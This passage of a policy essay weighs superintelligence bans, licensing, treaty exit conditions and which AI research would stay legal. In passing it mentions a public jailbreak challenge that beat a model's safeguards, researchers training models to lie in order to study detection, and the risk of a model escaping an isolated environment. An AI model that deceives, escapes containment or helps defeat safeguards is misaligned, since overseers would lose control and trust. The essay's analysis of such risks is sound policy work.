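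Democrats are also unlikely to vote as a bloc for a ban. Landes doubts that they would unite behind a bill with 20-year prison sentences, and Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that the party's likely presidential candidates were avoiding Sanders's proposed pause. Opinion in the party can change quickly, though. When Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres in late 2025, most Democrats asked about it rejected the idea. By the following August, candidates across the political spectrum were calling for state-level pauses. In November, voters passed about 33 local measures restricting data centres, but Landes attributes this mostly to concerns about electricity bills and noise, so the results are weak evidence of what those voters think about superintelligence.

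In *After landslide win, Democrats now pressed to deliver on promises*, Murray and Miranda report that Chuck Schumer, who is likely to lead the Senate, sidestepped a question about abolishing the filibuster. Supporters of an AI law might regret abolishing it. Without the filibuster, a bare majority of senators could pass a ban or a licensing law, but a bare majority could also repeal it a few years later. Keeping the filibuster would let 41 senators block repeal long after the law had lost its popularity.

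Trump prefers voluntary measures. In late September 2026 he and a group of technology executives agreed on a White House accord. As El Balad describes it, the companies will let independent bodies evaluate their models and will meet regularly to work out best practices, with no binding federal rules. A voluntary accord is the least durable kind of restraint, because a company could stop complying without breaking any law, and the next president could drop it without asking Congress.

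Wiblin thinks that some narrower measures could pass despite the veto. He expects bipartisan majorities for tighter controls on chip exports, and possibly for whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports and "kill switches". Congress could also bar companies from training more powerful models until they fix the security weaknesses that let China steal their existing ones. This would work a little like a licence, though the only condition would be security. Congress could put other measures into bills that the president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin's main candidate for this is more money for the government's existing AI testing centre.

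Licensing probably has better prospects than a ban over the next two years, mainly because Congress can pass parts of it separately. Congress could set up a testing centre, require incident reports or set security rules, all of which would be useful to a future licensing authority. There is no obvious way to divide a ban on superintelligence like this. But a law that made developers wait for approval would face much the same veto as a ban, since Trump's administration has also rejected mandatory licensing.

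Wiblin guesses that it would take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack to change Trump's mind or produce a majority that could override him. Politicians would then need a message that the public could grasp at once, and he expects the slogan to be "ban superintelligence". He also expects most of the legislators involved to know much less about AI than those who work on it now, which is a reason to draft the law beforehand. A ban passed after such a shock might lose public support as memory of the event faded, and would then survive only if enough senators blocked repeal.

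### How an agreement might end

A law can also set out in advance how it should end. Finke examined this question for international agreements in a study for a research workshop in July 2026. He assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to limit training compute, as in the draft treaty, and that some countries with weaker AI industries have not joined. The limit rises each time a relaxation condition is met, and after enough increases the agreement would formally remain in force but no longer restrict training in practice.

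He judges each possible condition by four criteria, in order of importance. The first is accuracy, which means the condition should be met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try hard to satisfy it on paper. The second is sovereignty, because a government that sees no lawful way out is more likely to cheat. The third is verifiability, or how easily everyone can tell that the condition has been met, and the fourth is precedent in earlier treaties. The ratings are his own judgements.

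| What would loosen the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since the agreement states no condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A member withdraws, citing extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
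| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that members write later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

No condition does well on every criterion. Progress in safety is the only one with high accuracy, but it has hardly any precedent and is harder to verify than a date. The medium accuracy rating for a period without incidents looks generous because, as Finke says, years without incidents under a limit don't show that AI would be safe without it, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose.

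None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed specifies what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to end. Most simply let members leave. A country can withdraw from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests", and the country itself decides whether they have. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but the United States still considers it bound by the treaty. The United States used a similar clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences since 1972. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, one member's exit ended the agreement for everyone, as Japan's did at the end of 1936.

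Notice periods for withdrawal vary. The Washington treaty required two years, and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons requires one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months, not the six that Finke gives. Leaving out the exit clause wouldn't make an agreement permanent, since the members could still end it together. International law also lets a country leave in rare cases when circumstances have changed fundamentally. Finke thinks this might apply if an outsider got a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

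He recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any member could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it.

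The model for this is the treaty on the ozone layer. In 1985 governments promised to research the problem, and two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would start the limits on AI at once and leave only the terms of exit for later, because AI is moving much faster than ozone depletion did. This seems sensible because nobody can yet write a good test for safe superintelligence.

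The limit is vulnerable to deadlock. Extending it would require the members' agreement, so a country that wanted to resume the race could apparently refuse every condition until the five years ran out. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of members could be enough, but this would help only if the group excluded the country holding out. Keeping the limit in place until members agree to raise it would remove the incentive to stall, but it would also make some governments less willing to sign.

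Over five years, better training methods could also weaken a compute limit while the members were still negotiating how to relax it. If training methods kept tripling in efficiency each year, a model trained at the same limit at the end of the period would match one trained today with 243 times as much compute (3^5).

Finke bases the four months' notice on the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre, which took about four months. Members would therefore have time to respond if an outsider started building one. But a member that already runs older models in large data centres wouldn't have to build anything before it left. With 100,000 H100s, it could pass the draft treaty's limit within hours of its notice expiring. The other members would have four months to dissuade it, and they would need inspectors on site until the last day. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no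 outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

### Who would certify consensus and buy-in?

The Statement on Superintelligence would lift its prohibition once there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". In Finke's table, scientific consensus belongs with progress in safety, so it could be an accurate condition if somebody could establish it.

Finke suggests that governments might appoint a council of experts, but they would then have to decide what to ask it. If they asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next 25 years, the answer would depend heavily on personal judgement, and a government more worried about unemployment might not accept it as the deciding question. A narrower question is easier to answer, but the answer can mislead. In one test that Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours trying to get past a model's safeguards, and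 none of them extracted harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days, so a council that had certified the safeguards after the first test would have had to withdraw its certificate.

Choosing the council's members would be just as contentious. The companies that want to build advanced AI employ many of the people who know most about it, and several of the best-known independent scientists have signed the call for a prohibition. The United States and China would each want their own experts. A survey of the whole field would avoid hand-picking experts, but someone would still have to decide who counted as a scientist and whether "broad" meant 70% or 95%. Finke expects a survey of American and Chinese experts today would produce contradictory answers and no clear majority.

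The Montreal Protocol offers a partial solution. Expert panels report on the ozone layer and on possible substitutes for the banned chemicals. Member governments use those reports to review the limits at least every four years, and they, rather than the scientists, take the blame for what they decide. An AI agreement could work the same way, although its experts may find it harder than ozone scientists do to measure what governments ask about.

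Public buy-in does badly on accuracy as Finke defines it, because people can support a dangerous system or oppose a safe one, but it is meant to show whether the people who would bear the risk have accepted it. A poll would be a poor way to find out because the result can depend on the wording. The AI Policy Institute found both 63% and 21% support for a ban among the same voters, and a company with billions at stake could pay for whichever wording suited it. A referendum has one official question and a public result. Austria's referendum shows that governments can respect even a very close result.

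It is also unclear whose approval would count. A superintelligence built in California could endanger people in Nigeria, who would have no vote in an American referendum. In China, which has no competitive national elections, the government itself would in effect certify that its people had consented.

The simplest body to certify public buy-in would be each country's legislature. Its votes are dated and recorded by name, and national governments would keep the decision, which Finke thinks they would insist on. But a legislature can vote to repeal any national ban, whether or not the ban mentions public buy-in, so the condition would add little to an ordinary prohibition. The scientific condition could add more if the law required an expert report before any such vote, though a later Congress could remove that requirement with the same majority it needed to lift the ban.

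## What research stays legal

Experts advising a legislature on ending a ban would need evidence about how to control stronger AI, and researchers would have to gather it while the ban was in force. A strict ban might forbid the experiments that could provide this evidence. By contrast, a licence that covers only the release of a model would let a company run any experiment internally, including ones that brought superintelligence closer.

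### Five projects under three laws

The deployment licence in the table is a simple version that requires approval before a powerful model is released but does not restrict training or internal use.

| Project | Draft treaty | Sanders and Casar bill | Deployment licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that predicts protein structures | Legal if small, but a large one needs approval or an exception | Probably legal. Unclear if it could help design a biological weapon | Legal to build, may need approval for release |
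| Interpretability work on an existing model | Mostly legal. Unclear if the findings would help people train better models | Legal to observe most models. Unclear which experiments count as modifying one | Legal |
| A more efficient training algorithm | Forbidden if it improves general-purpose AI | Apparently legal on models below the threshold | Legal |
| A safety test that needs a new frontier model | Forbidden without an exception | Forbidden during the pause, then needs approval | Legal |
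| An AI agent that automates AI research | Forbidden, but hard to detect | Forbidden. Unclear how much automation counts | Legal inside the company |

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, took roughly 3 × 10^21 operations to train. Anyone with 16 H100 chips could repeat the training in about two days, and the treaty wouldn't require them to tell inspectors. But ESM3, a larger protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took 1.07 × 10^24 operations. That is 7% over the treaty's main limit, so its developer would have to ask for an exception.

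Both models are far below the bill's threshold of 10^25, but the bill also bans AI that can help design biological weapons, and a model good at designing proteins might also design a toxin. EvolutionaryScale trained the published version of ESM3 without data on viruses and some dangerous toxins, which might be enough to comply. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a tool that only a trained biologist could misuse.

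Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained networks. The treaty would let them keep doing this with existing models, though a large project might need approval. In 2024, Google DeepMind trained hundreds of small networks to help people interpret its Gemma 2 models, using about 15% of the compute it had used to train one of those models. That is about 6 × 10^22 operations, which falls in the treaty's monitored band if inspectors count the small networks' combined compute.

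Under the bill, nobody could modify or fine-tune a model above the threshold during the pause, according to The Standard. Researchers could presumably still observe such a model while it runs. But they often learn more by switching off part of the network and seeing what the model can no longer do, and a court might consider that a modification. Some safety researchers also train a model to lie so that they can practise detecting lies. Such a model would have one of the traits the bill forbids, so even possessing it might be illegal.

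The treaty is meant to prevent the development of faster ways to train general-purpose models, but the bill regulates AI systems rather than ideas, so a laboratory could apparently keep improving its methods on smaller models. If it made training three times as efficient, it could legally build a model that would previously have needed almost 3 × 10^25 operations. The Standard reports that the secretary would adjust the threshold annually, so the laboratory might have up to a year to build such a model before the threshold changed.

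Suppose a team wants to know whether models get better at hiding their intentions as they become more capable, and needs a stronger model than any that exists. The treaty's technical body could approve this as a safety evaluation, unless the United States or China vetoed it. Under the bill, the team would have to wait for the pause to end. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that any company building advanced AI would then need a charter from the new department. Even with a charter, the team might be breaking the law if it found that its model deceives people, because nobody may possess such a model.

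The two bans and the deployment licence differ most over agents that automate AI research. According to Reason, the bill would forbid such agents even for internal use. Scher and colleagues want AI development to stop before such an agent exists, because the inspectors they propose would mainly monitor training, and someone could build an agent from an existing model without a large training run.

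Restrictions on research may already be late. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) describes a paper by Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, who wrote in a personal capacity. It cites Anthropic's report that in August 2026 the company's AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. A licence required only for deployment would not cover this internal work.

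### Forbidding research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research that advances towards superintelligence and research that would make the treaty harder to verify. The second category would presumably include a method for training a large model across thousands of home computers, because monitoring data centres would no longer be enough to verify compliance. The restrictions could later extend to approaches other than today's neural networks if any looked likely to lead to superintelligence.

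Besides interviewing researchers, inspectors could look for forbidden work by checking monitored training runs against the treaty's list of approved methods. If a company used an unfamiliar method, they would treat this as evidence that someone had done forbidden research. This could catch secret work, but it would also catch harmless work. A student who found a better way to train medical models would have to get it onto the list before using it in a run of more than 10^22 operations, and might have to explain how she found it.

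Narrow restrictions would be hard to draft because the same idea can serve very different purposes. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. Every leading chatbot now depends on the transformer, and AlphaFold 2 uses a variant of it to predict protein shapes. An official classifying the transformer in 2017 would probably have called it a translation tool and allowed it.

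The restrictions would also have to cover publication, because nobody can withdraw an algorithm once thousands of people have read about it. Limits on publication would meet the strongest objections. A government can treat a training run of 10^24 operations as an industrial activity, like running a reactor, but a page of mathematics looks much more like speech. In 2000, a US federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

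Scher and colleagues reply that the US government already restricts the publication of nuclear research. That precedent is weaker than it seems, because such restrictions can fail. In March 1979, a federal judge thought the danger grave enough to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author said he had used only public sources. The government dropped the case that September after other people published similar material, and the magazine printed the article in November.

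University researchers could also object that a list of approved methods reverses the normal academic rule that people may investigate whatever the law doesn't forbid. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and say they propose it only because they see no other way to stop superintelligence. They hope to do almost no damage outside AI, but accept that the restrictions within it might have to be fairly broad.

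They also concede that an authoritarian government could abuse a system that tracks researchers and monitors training. To reduce this risk, they suggest shared control by several countries, narrow legal powers and transparency. Their main reply is that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might put one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history.

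This reply works for readers who already expect superintelligence soon. Readers who doubt it is coming would see a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection against a speculative danger. Shared control is also less reassuring than it sounds, because one of the two governments initially in charge would be China's, which already censors its academics.

### The tools Aguirre would permit

Aguirre thinks people can have most of what they want from AI without AGI. He calls the permitted alternative "Tool AI", which can be very capable as long as it doesn't combine high autonomy, high generality and superhuman intelligence. He expects such tools to transform medicine, speed up scientific discovery and improve education, while people keep making the important decisions.

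A system with any two of the three properties could still qualify for lighter rules, as a self-driving car would. A personal assistant might qualify if it acted independently across many tasks but wasn't intelligent enough to cause a disaster. A highly intelligent general-purpose model could also qualify if it could answer questions but not act on its own. Keep the Future Human notes that a system lacking two of the properties would qualify even more easily.

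Under this scheme the protein model would be legal, and so would most interpretability work. The research agent would face restrictions once it could replace a team of scientists. In a footnote, Aguirre also says it would be wise to ban some intrinsically dangerous development outright, including systems that replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or are deliberately deceptive. Read strictly, that last item could cover models that safety researchers build to lie, but he pairs "deceptive" with "malicious", so he probably means something else.

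The highly capable model that only answers questions is the hardest of these to keep within what the law permits. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, mainly as a chatbot. Sixteen days later, an independent developer published Auto-GPT, a free program that gave GPT-4 a goal and fed its answers back to it as new instructions. It worked badly because GPT-4 wasn't capable enough, and a stronger model in the same program would do better. Whether a model only answers questions or also acts on its own depends mostly on the software around it, which anyone with access to the model can replace.

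A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can at least watch for this and cut users off. The chips Aguirre proposes, which need regular permission to keep working, would also help. Once the developer publishes the weights, neither method works reliably. A law based on Aguirre's distinction would therefore have to treat a powerful general model with public weights as autonomous, whatever its developer intended.

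Narrowness is harder to undo than passivity, because a protein model can't learn law without a lot more training, and inspectors can look for the compute that training uses. But people can connect narrow tools to one another. If a weak general assistant could call on a superhuman programmer, a superhuman chemist and a superhuman planner, the combination might have all three properties even though no part of it did. Aguirre wants people to combine tools under human oversight, so a regulator would have to examine the whole system and check that the oversight was real.

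### Viruses, embryos and cannabis

Governments have tried to restrict dangerous research before while leaving useful research legal. On 17 October 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The National Institutes of Health told researchers on 18 projects to stop and later exempted seven of the projects. The head of a funding agency could grant an exemption for work urgently needed to protect public health or national security.

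Those seven exemptions suggest that the pause had covered some valuable work. For example, MERS doesn't readily infect ordinary mice, so scientists had been adapting the virus to them in order to test vaccines. This was a step towards treating the disease, although adapting a virus to a new mammal sounds alarming. On 19 December 2017, the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review before funding, which is closer to a licence.

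The pause applied only to federal money, so a privately funded laboratory could have carried on. This gap mattered little in virology, where the government paid for much of the work. A similar pause would hardly affect frontier AI, because companies pay for most of it. The agencies that granted the exemptions also funded the research, which gave them some reason to be generous. An AI company that judged its own requests for safety exemptions would have a much stronger reason.

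British embryo law combines a ban and a licence more neatly. Since the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990, scientists have needed a licence to study human embryos and have had to stop within 14 days. In 2001, Parliament also made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a womb, punishable by up to ten years in prison. But in 2004 the regulator licensed scientists in Newcastle to clone human embryos for medical research. The scientists had to destroy the embryos long before they could become babies.

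The 14-day limit barely restricted research for 25 years, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. In 2016 two teams reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. It came under pressure as soon as it began to restrict research, and in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its blanket opposition to going past 14 days.

Aguirre's compute cap resembles the original 14-day limit on embryo research, since no model had reached the cap when he proposed it. The treaty's limit of 10^24 operations would interrupt work immediately, because developers passed it years ago. Embryologists also know what an embryo grows into and roughly how long it takes, but nobody knows how far any particular model is from superintelligence.

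American cannabis research is the most discouraging of the three precedents. Congress put cannabis in the most restricted class of drugs in 1970. Scientists could still study it with permission from the Drug Enforcement Administration, but clinical trials also needed clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Until 2021, their only legal American source was a farm at the University of Mississippi. One team got FDA clearance in 2011 to test smoked cannabis on veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder but didn't treat its first volunteer until 2017. The team reported in 2021 that cannabis had done no better than a placebo.

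In December 2022, President Biden signed a law that gave officials 60 days to approve an application for cannabis research or ask for more information. By then, millions of Americans were legally buying cannabis under state law. The federal ban had held back scientists for decades while doing little to stop people from using the drug.

A ban on advanced AI in only one country could go wrong in the same way. Safety researchers there would wait for permits while developers abroad built the systems that the research was supposed to make safe. If the ban held everywhere, delaying safety research by several years would do much less harm, because the danger would be delayed as well.

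### Safety research on stronger models

Some safety research needs models more powerful than a ban would allow. OpenAI's now-disbanded Superalignment team wanted AI systems to take over the work of making later systems safe. Scher and colleagues write that this is still a major focus at Anthropic. A ban would prevent this automated research, which, if it worked, might achieve more in a few years than humans could in decades.

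Scher and colleagues call relying on this plan "an irresponsible gamble". An early AGI might not be capable enough to solve the problem, and a more capable one would be more dangerous to use. Researchers would also need either an AI that sincerely wanted to help or a way to get honest work from one that didn't. Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could be confident of having either.

Supporters of a ban have good reason to think it would leave safety researchers plenty to do. Without a stronger model, researchers could still spend years studying why today's models cheat and lie, and why people can talk them into ignoring their safeguards. The Los Angeles Times quotes Uribe, the OpenAI safety researcher who endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, on superintelligence: "we shouldn't be playing such games". The bill might make his own work harder, so his support is mild evidence that not all safety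 researchers consider access to stronger models essential.

A method that stops current models from lying might only teach stronger ones to lie better. The obvious test is to try it on a stronger model, which is why the safety exception in the draft treaty matters so much. If the technical body never granted an exception, scientists might spend decades refining methods that fail the first time they are needed.

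A licence that favours safety research has a different problem, because the same research often improves both safety and capability. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly to help it pursue goals that are hard to write down. In early 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Later that year, the method helped make ChatGPT one of the most successful products in the industry's history. An official could have correctly approved the method as safety research and still helped start the race to develop AI.

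An authority could reduce this problem by copying the British rule on cloned embryos, which allows the experiment but bans the product. It might let a company train a stronger model for a safety test on condition that the company never sold it, used it to build a successor or let it leave a secure site. Companies that wanted a product would have no reason to apply, and the conditions would barely affect those that only wanted the test results. However, few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model under these conditions, so governments would probably have to pay.

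Hinton and his co-authors propose something similar for automated AI research. As InfoCom describes their paper, governments would place auditors inside the leading companies, and would watch high-stakes experiments and be able to stop them. The companies would do risky work in secure, isolated environments. They think full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand people who now develop the most advanced models, so a small mistake in approving an experiment could grow quickly. The Hugging Face attack suggests that companies aren't yet good at building secure, isolated environments.

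While the restriction holds everywhere, the authority has a strong reason to refuse doubtful experiments. A team whose useful safety test is refused can apply again next year with a better case, but allowing a dangerous experiment could lead to a model that escapes or a training method that everyone soon knows. This reason is weaker if a rival is still building, because the refused test might have been the last chance to learn something before the rival's system arrived.
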